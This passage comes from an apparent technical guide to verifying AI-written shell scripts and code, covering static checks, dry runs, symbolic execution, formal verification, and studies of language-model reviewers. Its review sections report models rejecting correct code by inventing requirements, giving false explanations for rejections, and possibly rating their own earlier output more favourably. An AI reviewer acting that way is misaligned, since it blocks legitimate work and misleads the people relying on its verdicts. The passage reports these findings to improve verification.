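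All 198 refusals of valid commands involved real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible remedy. It used a language model to convert the manuals of 120 commands into structured lists of options and arguments, and 99.7% of the entries were correct. Until such lists are common, checkers can follow Althoubi's advice to block commands with broken syntax or a missing program and only warn about unknown options. In a longer script, a report of a missing program can also be a false alarm, because an earlier line may install it.

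The check in the last row of the table skips every option with one dash and several letters, which could be either one option or several short ones run together. None of the artificial errors had this form, so the check missed none of them by skipping these options. It would miss more errors with `find`, because `-type`, `-name`, `-mtime` and `-delete` all have this form. Even the full check looks up the option but ignores its value, so it would accept `-mtime +30d`, which GNU `find` rejects.

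The check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command. Reading a tool's help text for the first time can take a few seconds, but the software can save the result.

### Packages and files that do not exist

Scripts often install packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named in their answers did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers named at least one such package. The rate can be far higher for small open models. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 63.1% of the Rust packages that one 1.5-billion-parameter model recommended did not exist.

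Looking up a name in the registry catches these inventions, but it can also flag correct code, because the name in an import statement may differ from the name in the registry. Python programs load the package PyYAML with `import yaml`, for example. In an earlier version of the study, Churilov listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but at least 26 of them came from correct import statements of this kind.

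A package name that exists in a registry may still belong to the wrong package. Of 2,282 package names that the models invented, 25 were in the registries about six months later, and one of those packages had contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had removed as malware. Comparing a script's packages with a list that the project already uses is therefore safer than checking only that they exist.

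File lookups have a similar weakness. If `LOG_DIR` is empty, the lookup finds `/`, which always exists, so the check has to test the variable itself before adding the slash.

When an agent edits a configuration file, its software can check that the text to be replaced is still there. Althoubi applied 640 edits, in several formats, to 224 Python files. Edits that gave only line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of the files once the text had shifted by a line. Edits that quoted the old text exactly failed with an error when the software could not find that text. They never changed the wrong place, provided the software rejected ambiguous matches.

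### Dry runs

Many tools can show what they would do without doing it, such as `rsync --dry-run` for copying files, `git clean -n` for removing untracked files and `terraform plan` for setting up cloud servers. In the log script, replacing `-delete` with `-print` lists the files instead of deleting them. The manual for `find` recommends adding `-depth` as well, because `-delete` turns on `-depth` and this can change which files the command reaches.

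A dry run reads the real files, so it can reveal faults that no static check can find. If the log directory is a symbolic link, the dry run lists no files. With `-mtime 30`, it lists only files from a single day and omits the older ones. But a person or another program has to check the list against the files that should be on it.

Printing the file names on one line can also hide an error. Putting `echo` in front of `rm -f` in the `xargs` version prints `app copy.log` with its space, which looks correct even though `xargs` has split the name into two arguments. Replacing `rm -f` with `printf '%s\n'` prints each argument on its own line, which exposes the split.

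Bash has no dry run for a whole script, and a dry run of separate steps can mislead. If one step creates a directory and the next copies a file into it, the second may fail in the dry run because the directory does not exist yet. Files can also change between the dry run and the real one. Terraform reduces this risk by letting the user save a plan and apply it unchanged later.

### Following every path through a script

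A dry run shows what happens from one starting state, while symbolic execution covers many at once by treating unknown values as symbols and following the different paths they allow. Lazarek and colleagues built SaSh, a tool that uses symbolic execution to check shell scripts.

For example, the Steam script tries to enter its own directory and save the path in `STEAMROOT`. SaSh analyzes both the case where this succeeds and the case where it fails and leaves the variable empty. Hundreds of lines later, the script runs `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which becomes `rm -rf /*` if the variable is empty. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all hold, confirms that the script can reach this command with the variable empty. SaSh found the bug in 4.8 seconds. Testing that `STEAMROOT` is not empty before running `rm` fixes the bug. SaSh then stops warning, but ShellCheck still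 warns about the repaired script.

SaSh found 115 of the 116 documented bugs and raised no false alarms about them in the repaired programs. The researchers had derived its eight categories of bad behaviour from the same collection, so it will probably do less well on other scripts. It also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, and the maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. It missed one documented bug, in a script that deleted a directory the user had named. Many scripts do this on purpose, and this was a bug only because the developer had not intended it.

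A script can pass SaSh's checks and still contain errors. By default, SaSh follows most loops for only three iterations, and it models each command as either succeeding or failing completely. It also relies on hand-written descriptions of what commands do, and treats a command without one as having no effect. Without a description of `find -delete`, for example, it would report nothing dangerous in the log script. Lamprou and colleagues generate such descriptions automatically by running each command in a sandbox with many combinations of options and files. The generated descriptions were correct for 59 of 60 commands.

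### Proving that a program meets a request

SaSh checks for behaviour that is almost always unwanted. To prove that a script does what a particular user asked for, a verifier needs a specification, an exact statement of the required result.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a verifier for programs written in Ansible, a system for configuring servers. These programs, called playbooks, consist of tasks such as installing a package or copying a file, and each task calls a ready-made module.

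The specification is a query in a restricted language that resembles English. For a request to move a file, the query is `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`, where "remote" means the server rather than the computer that controls it. The user reads and confirms the query. A hand-built knowledge base supplies technical details, so the user can confirm "install numpy" without knowing that Debian calls the package `python3-numpy`.

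Astrogator then translates the query and the playbook into a small language for reading and changing a system's state, and executes both symbolically. If the query is to create `/etc/file.txt` if it does not already exist, Astrogator follows one case in which the file exists and one in which it does not, because it has no information about the server. It records the changes made in each case. For every case in the query, it looks for a compatible case in the playbook that makes all the required changes. If it compared only the final states, a playbook could match by assuming that the file was already there.

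A playbook may do more than the query requires, or depend on something the query leaves out, such as an existing user account. Astrogator allows this because requests are rarely complete. Someone who asks for a copy of a Git repository may be glad if the playbook installs Git first. The verifier can list such additions and assumptions for the user to review.

For the experiment, six models wrote ten playbooks for each of 21 tasks. The researchers ran the playbooks on virtual machines with up to three versions of Linux, except for one task's playbooks, which they could not run and inspected by hand. Only 334 of the 1,260 playbooks were correct. GPT-4 did best, with 108 correct out of 210. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

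| Playbooks | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 277 | 57 | 334 |
| Incorrect | 70 | 856 | 926 |

Astrogator's false acceptance rate was 7.6% and its false rejection rate was 17.1%. Of the 347 playbooks it accepted, 20% were wrong, mainly because the models had written so many bad ones. If a better model failed 5% of the time and the verifier's two error rates stayed the same, only about 0.5% of the accepted playbooks would be wrong, but nearly four in five rejections would be false alarms.

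Most of the false rejections, 39 of 57, happened because the knowledge base allowed only one answer where several were valid. For instance, it required the line `LC_ALL=C` and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which works equally well. The other 18 playbooks used features that Astrogator does not support.

Astrogator does not support Ansible's blocks, which group tasks, or handlers, which run code after a task. The more serious gap is shell commands, because Astrogator has no description of what they do. It would therefore reject a playbook that simply ran the correct log script. The models were told to avoid shell commands, but 130 playbooks contained them. The query language is also limited mainly to files, packages and user accounts.

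### When the specification is wrong

Of the 70 incorrect playbooks that Astrogator accepted, 61 would have worked under extra assumptions, and 49 of the 70 came from a single task. That task was to copy a file from one place on the server to another, but the playbooks copied it from the controlling computer. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if both computers had the same file. Nobody reviewed the assumptions in the experiment. A user who did could have rejected all 61, cutting the false acceptance rate to about 1%, but the study did not test whether users would notice the problem.

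Another seven playbooks passed because the query required less than its wording suggests. Some of them overwrote `/etc/file.txt` even if it already existed. Most people would take "create the file if it does not exist" to mean that an existing file should be left unchanged. Astrogator counted overwriting it as an additional change, which the query did not forbid. Queries in a language close to English are easy to confirm, though they are also easy to misread in this way. Forbidding every change that the query does not mention would solve the problem, but it would also reject the playbook that helpfully installs Git.

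The researchers wrote all the queries themselves. In everyday use a model would probably write them, and it could misread the request the same way in both the query and the script. If a specification for the log script required deleting files whose age "is 30 days", a verifier could correctly prove that `-mtime 30` satisfies it. Councilman and colleagues therefore insist that the user confirm the query, but the user still has to notice that "is" should be "is more than".

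### Checks to run every time

For a shell script, a sensible minimum is to run `bash -n` on the whole file, check that its commands exist on the machine that will run it, and run ShellCheck. Python programs should get a type check, and any script that installs packages needs a registry lookup. These checks usually take seconds at most and give the same result if the script, tools and environment haven't changed, so an agent's software can run them every time instead of relying on the model to do so.

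Syntax errors and packages that do not exist should block the script. Unknown options and most linter findings are more useful as warnings sent back to the model, since many are false alarms. The parser and the command lookup mostly catch faults that would have caused an error message anyway. They are most valuable in long scripts, where the message might otherwise appear only after earlier lines had changed something.

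If a script deletes or overwrites files, a dry run is worth the extra time wherever the tool offers one. Every variable in a path that the script deletes should also have the `:?` guard.

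## Asking a second model whether the script is correct

The faulty `-mtime 30` passes the parser and ShellCheck because neither checks the script against the request. A language model can read both and judge whether they match. It needs no test environment or formal specification, and it usually reviews a short script in a few seconds. But it approves some faulty scripts and rejects some correct ones, and the balance between these errors varies greatly with the code and the question it is asked.

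### The basic procedure

The reviewer receives the request word for word and the script exactly as it would run. For the log script, the prompt could read:

```
Request: delete the log files older than 30 days under the directory
in LOG_DIR. Count age in whole days, as find does.
System: Linux, Bash, GNU find.
Script: find "${LOG_DIR:?}" -type f -name '*.log' -mtime 30 -delete

Judge only whether the script does what the request asks and nothing else.
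Do not rewrite it. First work out what each part of the script does.
Then choose a verdict: correct, incorrect or cannot tell.
Answer in JSON with the fields "reason" and "verdict", in that order.
```

The sentence about whole days resolves an ambiguity in the request that could otherwise lead a reviewer to reject the correct script. The software should treat "cannot tell" and any answer it cannot parse as a rejection.

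Before relying on a reviewer, one has to test it on scripts of known quality. A good test set contains a correct and an incorrect script for each request, without comments that give away which is which. The test has to measure both false acceptance and false rejection, since a reviewer that rejected every script would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

### Early reviewers for Bash

In *ScriptSmith* (2025), Aggarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues described a system that writes, reviews and repairs Bash scripts without running them. They built it at IBM for engineers who deal with failures in running services. A syntax checker first removes scripts that don't parse. A model then describes what the script does and compares the description with the request, once for similarities and once for differences. If either comparison shows a deviation, the system treats the script as incorrect, and a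 model explains the fault and writes a new version.

The reviews were not very accurate. Llama 3 70B wrote a correct script for 75% of 100 tasks. Two reviewers from the Llama 3 family agreed with the tests on 69% and 74% of these scripts, but a check that accepted every script would have agreed on 75%. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did somewhat better on 50 of the tasks, where 78% of the scripts were correct and the reviewer judged 84% of them correctly.

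On another 153 tasks, four experts judged 42% of the first scripts correct, while the automatic tests passed 27%. Some of the gap came from different readings of the request. For example, the experts accepted a script that listed disk usage for subfolders as well as for the folder itself, but the tests failed it. The experts also read the model's explanations for the 88 scripts they considered faulty and found 61 of the explanations correct.

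*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2025) describes a later IBM method. The reviewer lists everything the request requires and everything the script does, then checks each list against the other. Checking the script's actions against the request can reveal an action that nobody asked for.

Vo and colleagues also sent the reviewer's objections back to the model that wrote the script. On 50 system administration tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 72% to 82% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 52% to 76%. On two other sets of 50 tasks, the three models they tested gained between 2 and 6 percentage points.

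### Missed faults and false alarms

The most careful measurement of both error rates comes from hardware design. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair has one correct and one faulty module with the same specification. Language models made 97 of the faults in earlier experiments, and engineers planted the other 17 by hand. In simulation, each correct module passed its tests and each faulty one failed.

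Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time, without tools. The first two columns of figures show the results when the answer began with the verdict, and the last two when the model had to reason first.

| Reviewer | False acceptance, verdict first | False rejection, verdict first | False acceptance, reason first | False rejection, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
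| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
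| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 28.9% |

When the models gave their verdict first, eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the models rejected 325 correct modules and accepted 59 faulty ones. GPT-4.1 missed very few faults, mainly because it rejected most of the modules it reviewed.

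Mahmud found three recurring causes of false rejection. Models misapplied the rules of Verilog, added requirements that were not in the specification, or rejected valid constructs from the newer SystemVerilog standard. A Bash reviewer could make similar mistakes, for instance by rejecting the log script because it keeps no record of what it deletes.

A correct rejection can also come with a false explanation. Two models judged the explanations in all 1,309 correct rejections, a third settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models classed as false. About 94% of the explanations named the real fault, but only 47 of the 84 from Llama 3.3 70B did. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that had the wrong kind of reset, but they blamed a legal line and never mentioned the reset. If software passes such an explanation to the model that wrote the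 code, that model may change the legal line and leave the fault in place.

The reviewers' stated confidence did not help much either, at least for models that answered briefly. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and was wrong about 21% of them.

In Mahmud's test, the reviewing models caught planted faults, such as a swapped operator, more often than faults that a model had really made. On the 42 circuits for which Mahmud had both kinds, the twelve reviewers together missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). This may be because a planted fault changes one visible token in otherwise good code, while a model's own mistake sits in code that looks right as a whole. A test set made by deleting quotation marks from good scripts would therefore probably make a reviewer look better than it is.

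### Reasons before the verdict

A model writes its answer from left to right, so it cannot use a later explanation to change a verdict it has already given. In 15 of the answers that began with a verdict, the explanation reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical function. When the models had to reason before giving a verdict, they judged all 15 cases correctly.

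Mahmud also tested the order of verdict and reason separately from an instruction to trace the circuit step by step, using the three models that had gained the most (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4). When the models gave the verdict first without the instruction, they judged an average of 73.5% of the modules correctly. Adding the instruction while keeping the verdict first made their answers about three times as long, but the average was 72.2%. When the models gave the reason first, the average was 81.4% without the instruction and 86.7% with it.

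Models that already reason at length before answering gained little from the new order, but requesting it takes almost no effort, so it is still a sensible default.

Asking for the reason first can also make a reviewer more lenient. GPT-4.1 mini's false rejection rate fell from 53.5% to 18.4%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. If 10% of the scripts are wrong, the formula for errors left after a check gives an error rate among accepted scripts of 0.6% with the verdict first and 1.9% with the reason first. That increase is not worth accepting for scripts that delete files, though a reviewer that rejects more than half of all correct scripts is hardly usable either. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B changed in the same direction, but their rises in false acceptance were not statistically significant. The best solution is to use a better model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed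 no faults with the reason first and rejected only 3.5% of the correct modules.

### Asking the same reviewer again

Taking a majority vote over several reviews helps only if the reviewer's errors are fairly random. Mahmud had Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4 each review every module five times at temperature 0.7. Compared with a single review at temperature 0, the vote lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points, because 93% to 94% of the modules received the same verdict all five times.

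GPT-5.4's individual reviews were right 84% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five reviews would have been right about 97% of the time, but it was right only 83%. All five reviews were wrong for 28 of the 228 modules, and independent errors would almost never produce even one such module.

Results for other kinds of judging are mostly similar. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B as a judge of other models' answers. The model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, three votes with the same prompt changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points.

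*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports better results from voting. On a task scored against human ratings, the majority of three runs was more accurate than a single run would be on average, and for two models it was more accurate than the best of the three runs. Voting may help there because those models' ratings varied from run to run.

Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts makes the result more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took a vote of 11 verdicts. These figures measure agreement with the model's most common verdict, which may be wrong.

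Running the reviewer five times on a few dozen scripts is a cheap way to test whether voting is worth trying. If the five verdicts on each script are nearly always identical, further votes are a waste of money. Voting across different models is more likely to help because their errors overlap less.

### Whether reviewers reject too much

Earlier results for ordinary code looked far worse than Mahmud's. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on correct and faulty versions of short Python functions. The functions came from HumanEval, from a similar collection called MBPP, and from QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with one fault each. They used three prompts. In the first they asked only for a yes or no, in the second they also asked for an explanation, and in the longest they asked for a corrected program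 as well.

The reviewing models rejected much of the correct code, and usually rejected more when they had to explain their verdict and fix the code. When GPT-4o was asked only for a verdict, its false rejection rate was 26.2% on HumanEval and 35.9% on MBPP. With the longest prompt, these rates rose to 73.2% and 87.9%. The longer prompts also reduced GPT-4o's false acceptances, which were already few. On MBPP, the longest prompt removed nearly all of its 19 false acceptances but added 267 false rejections.

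Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48.2% claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14.1% added a requirement that wasn't in the request, 13.2% claimed a boundary error (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed) and 11.7% misread the request. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

This is consistent with the benefit of reasoning first, because every one of these prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. The request for a corrected program could still influence the verdict, perhaps by suggesting that there was something to correct.

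### Wrong labels

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) checked the test material before repeating the experiment with six newer models. The released tests for MBPP defined their assertions, which compare a program's output with the expected value, inside a function that nothing called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag called the function, all 252 failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries.

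The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so one mislabelled program could count against a reviewer many times. Of the 528 different faulty versions, 277 did not compile, mostly because of wrong indentation, which the prompt had told reviewers to ignore. In 28 cases, correcting the indentation produced an apparently correct program, so a reviewer that followed the instruction was marked wrong.

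Farrag ran the programs against stricter tests where these existed and removed any whose label was wrong or could not be confirmed. The remaining set, together with Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, contained 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled faulty. Further checks found that 79 of the 424 still gave a wrong result for some valid input. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

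Many of the "false" rejections were therefore right. With the longest prompt, at least one reviewer rejected 135 of the 424 programs labelled correct. Of these, 77 were faulty, 29 had an ambiguous request or an input that might not be allowed, and 23 had no defect that Farrag could find.

The table shows how the average false rejection rate changed with the models and the labels.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
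|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after the further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop from the first row to the second came with newer models, but the sampling settings, system prompts and other details also changed. The next two drops come mainly from better labels, although the audited figures also include Java programs. With the original labels, Farrag's six models had false acceptance rates of 6.8% for the bare verdict and 5.6% for the longest prompt. After the audit, these rates were about 1.0% and 0.8%, and the further checks did not change them.

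The last row may be slightly too favourable, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. The row also excludes 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, for instance when a sum doesn't fit in a Java integer. If these count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. The low false acceptance rate was measured on planted faults, which Mahmud's reviewers caught more easily than real ones.

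Mahmud's benchmark had a milder version of the same problem. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "faulty" module failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half the faults that the reviewers appeared to miss, so Mahmud removed them. The set still includes a module whose supposedly correct version doesn't match its specification, and all twelve reviewers rejected it. When several good reviewers give the same specific reason for rejecting a script labeled correct, the label is the first thing to recheck.

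### What a proposed fix does

A rejection is more useful to a developer when it comes with an explanation and a fix. When the reviewers in Farrag's study correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews, or 85.1% on the two strictest sets of tests. Other models graded the explanations and rated 99.5% of them as identifying the planted fault.

Fixes to correct programs are riskier. After the audit, 406 rejections of programs labelled correct came with a fix. Of these fixes, 50 failed the tests and 21 did not run, 17.5% in total. Most of the 21 had changed a function's name or the type of its result. When programs that later proved faulty are excluded, 35 of the remaining 121 fixes (28.9%) broke the program.

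Software that applied every fix automatically could therefore do more harm than good when most scripts are correct. At the rates measured after the further checks, if 10 of 100 programs were faulty, automatic fixing would repair about 9 and break between one and two of the others. If only one were faulty, it would still break between one and two but could repair at most one. The two effects balance at a failure rate of roughly 2%, though the 28.9% comes from few programs, so the true figure could be between about 1% and 3%. These calculations assume that the rates for short functions also apply to scripts.

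Jin and Chen proposed using the fix to check the verdict. Their filter runs the original program and the fix on the same inputs. It overturns the rejection if the two behave identically, or if the original passes the tests and the fix fails. On MBPP, this cut the average false rejection rate from 69.0% to 28.9%, but the MBPP tests never ran.

In the replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of audited Python programs. In another 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct original gave different results on some input. Farrag examined these cases and found that the fix clearly matched the request in 57 and the original did in only 2. A fix that changes a script's behaviour can therefore reveal a real fault in the script, and someone should run both versions on the input where they differ before choosing between them.

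### Faults that reviewers overlook

The low rates of missed faults do not hold for every kind of code. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models 500 tasks with programs in C. Each task asked about one property:

- memory safety, meaning that the program uses only memory that belongs to it and releases it properly;
- the absence of overflows;
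- termination, meaning that the program always ends;
- whether the program can ever reach a certain error function;
- the absence of data races, in which parts of a program that run at the same time use the same piece of memory without coordination and at least one changes it.

Half of the programs had the property and half did not, as formal verification tools had established.

Here, by contrast, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by 1,069 to 148 in one run over all the models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 92.0% of the violations, while four models found fewer than half. Size did not explain the differences. The open model GPT-oss-20B found 84.1% of the violations, and Qwen3-Coder-480B, which is 24 times as large, found 74.8%.

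Violations were much harder to find in longer programs. Qwen3-32B found 90.0% of them in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate fell to 77.7% in that longer range. Models recognised safe programs about as often whatever their length.

Bayer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the missed violations. In 44% of them, the reviewing model had not considered the input or path that triggers the problem. In 27%, it had described the problem and then dismissed it as harmless. In 19%, its reasoning was faulty, and in 8% it confused "can" with "must", mostly in the tasks about termination.

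One program repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number until the number reaches zero. If the number is odd, it skips zero and wraps around to a huge value, and the program never stops. Mistral Large 3 identified the wrap-around but predicted that the number would eventually reach zero.

The prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis with the answer at the end, so answering before reasoning cannot explain these misses. More training on such problems helps. After further training on 3,208 records of how a symbolic execution tool found bugs, and with its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B recognised 67.3% of the violations instead of 49.4%. It also ran out of tokens more often, which lowered its score on the safe programs.

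Reviewers also miss things that ought to be in a program but aren't. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026) tested four reviewers that IBM used in production on 100 generated programs in COBOL, an old language that many business systems still use. Each program contained several deliberate errors, and the reviewers found about 45% to 63% of them. In an earlier set of programs, typical misses were a file operation without a check that it had succeeded, a variable without a starting value, and a file that the program used before opening it.

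These figures concern individual errors, so they are not false acceptance rates. A reviewer that finds one of three errors in a program has missed two, but it would still reject the program. Fandina and colleagues estimated the total number of errors by adding up what the reviewer and a rule-based checker had found, so the total omits errors that both missed and may include false alarms.

They then put the checker's findings into the reviewer's prompt as hints. This raised the best reviewer's share to 74.1%, mostly because it confirmed errors that the checker had already found. Keeping both lists would have covered 100% by definition, because the total was the two lists combined. The hints also seem to have narrowed the reviewers' search. With hints, the reviewers found only about 45% to 70% of the errors they had reported without hints, although some of that loss may be ordinary variation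 between runs.

For shell scripts, it is therefore safer to run ShellCheck and the reviewer separately and to take problems reported by either one seriously. Any review with ShellCheck's warnings in the prompt should be in addition to the review without them.

### What separates the cases

The next table compares the pooled or average error rates. The Python and Java rows give the rates for the bare verdict. Farrag calculated the averages for Jin and Chen's models.

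| Study | Code | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud, verdict first | Verilog modules, 6 to 134 lines | 4% | 24% |
| Jin and Chen, original labels | short Python functions | 12% | 42% |
| Farrag, after the further checks | short Python and Java functions | 1% | 4% |
| Bayer and colleagues | C programs, 8 to 398 lines | 31% | 4% |

Length is part of the explanation, at least for missed faults. But it doesn't explain everything, because many of the violations the models missed were in short programs, while Mahmud's reviewers missed few faults in modules of 20 or 30 lines.

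The question put to the reviewer probably matters as much. The Python and Verilog reviewers compared code with a request in ordinary language, which nearly always leaves something open, so a reviewer looking for a reason to object can find one. In the C tasks, the prompt defined the property exactly and told the models to ignore all other problems. This leaves less room for invented requirements, but a model that finds no violation will answer that the program is safe, even if it has overlooked the one input that violates the property. This explanation is likely but untested, because no study has varied only the wording of the question on the same code.

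The kind of fault also affects whether a reviewer catches it. Some faults are visible in the text of the script, such as an operator that contradicts the request, while others appear only when the reviewer imagines a particular state of the system. By this reasoning, a good reviewer should usually catch `-mtime 30` in the log script, because it matches files exactly 30 days old and the request was for older ones. The reviewer is more likely to overlook the unguarded `$LOG_DIR/`, which is harmless unless the variable is empty. A prompt can ask what happens if each variable is empty, if a file name contains a space, or if an earlier command fails. These questions belong in a separate review, since pointing the COBOL reviewers at particular errors appeared to distract them from others.

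Newer and stronger models make fewer of both kinds of error. In Farrag's study, when given the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. The 14 models in the C study are older, and current ones would probably find more violations. But when a better model writes the script, its mistakes are also harder to catch, so the reviewer's error rates need to be measured again on new scripts whenever the writing model or the reviewing model changes.

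## Whether the reviewer should be a different model

It is easiest to have the model that wrote the script review it, but a model that used `-mtime 30` for "more than 30 days" when writing the log script may well make the same mistake when reviewing it. Developers therefore often use a different model. Switching can change three things at once: the reviewer is a different model, it may be weaker or stronger than the writer, and it may work in a fresh conversation instead of the one that produced the script. A developer who changes all three cannot tell which change helped.

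### Errors that two reviewers share

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10% of incorrect scripts, and a script runs only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 1% of the incorrect scripts get through. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. In general, the false acceptance rate of the pair is

$$a_{12} = a_1 \cdot a_{2|1}$$

where $a_1$ is the first reviewer's false acceptance rate and $a_{2|1}$ is the share of its wrongly accepted scripts that the second reviewer also accepts. The second reviewer's overall false acceptance rate is a poor substitute for $a_{2|1}$, because the scripts that got past the first reviewer are usually the harder ones.

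If 10% of scripts are wrong and each reviewer rejects 4% of the correct ones, about 1.1% of the accepted scripts are wrong after one review. A second, independent reviewer lowers this to 0.1%, but one that also misses half of the wrong scripts the first reviewer missed lowers it only to 0.6%. Either way, the two reviewers together may reject up to 8% of the correct scripts.

Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies could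 also share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for each model's company and, where known, its architecture and size. They did not establish why. One plausible reason is that better models make fewer scattered mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are on questions that almost every model gets wrong. Suppose every model gets the same 5 questions in 100 wrong. If two weak models each miss another 20 at random, each shares about 37% of its errors with the other. If two strong models each miss only one more, each shares about 84%. The strong pair still has fewer errors in common (5 instead of about 9), so this is no reason to prefer weak reviewers,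 but a second strong reviewer adds less than its own accuracy suggests.

The 60% figure cannot be used as $a_{2|1}$ in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a closer measure, though not on code. Nine models labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the correction that applies to several scripts for one task, nine judges with that correlation are worth 9/(1 + 8 · 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Two reviewers with 10% error rates and this correlation would both be wrong about 4.5% of the time, close to the 5% in the example.

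Shared errors also occur in programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents from several companies write the same missile-defence program in Python, Rust and Pascal. The program decides from radar data whether to authorise a launch. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

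In a 1986 experiment, human programmers also failed on the same parts of this task, so common training data cannot fully explain shared failures. Some parts of a task are easy to get wrong, and they are also difficult for a reviewing model from another company.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

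### The same conversation or a fresh one

A model may defend a script it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tests whether the main cause is the form of the conversation, so that a model rates a patch more favourably when the patch appears as its own earlier message than when a user supplies it in a new conversation. If so, having the same model review the script in a new conversation would remove much of the bias.

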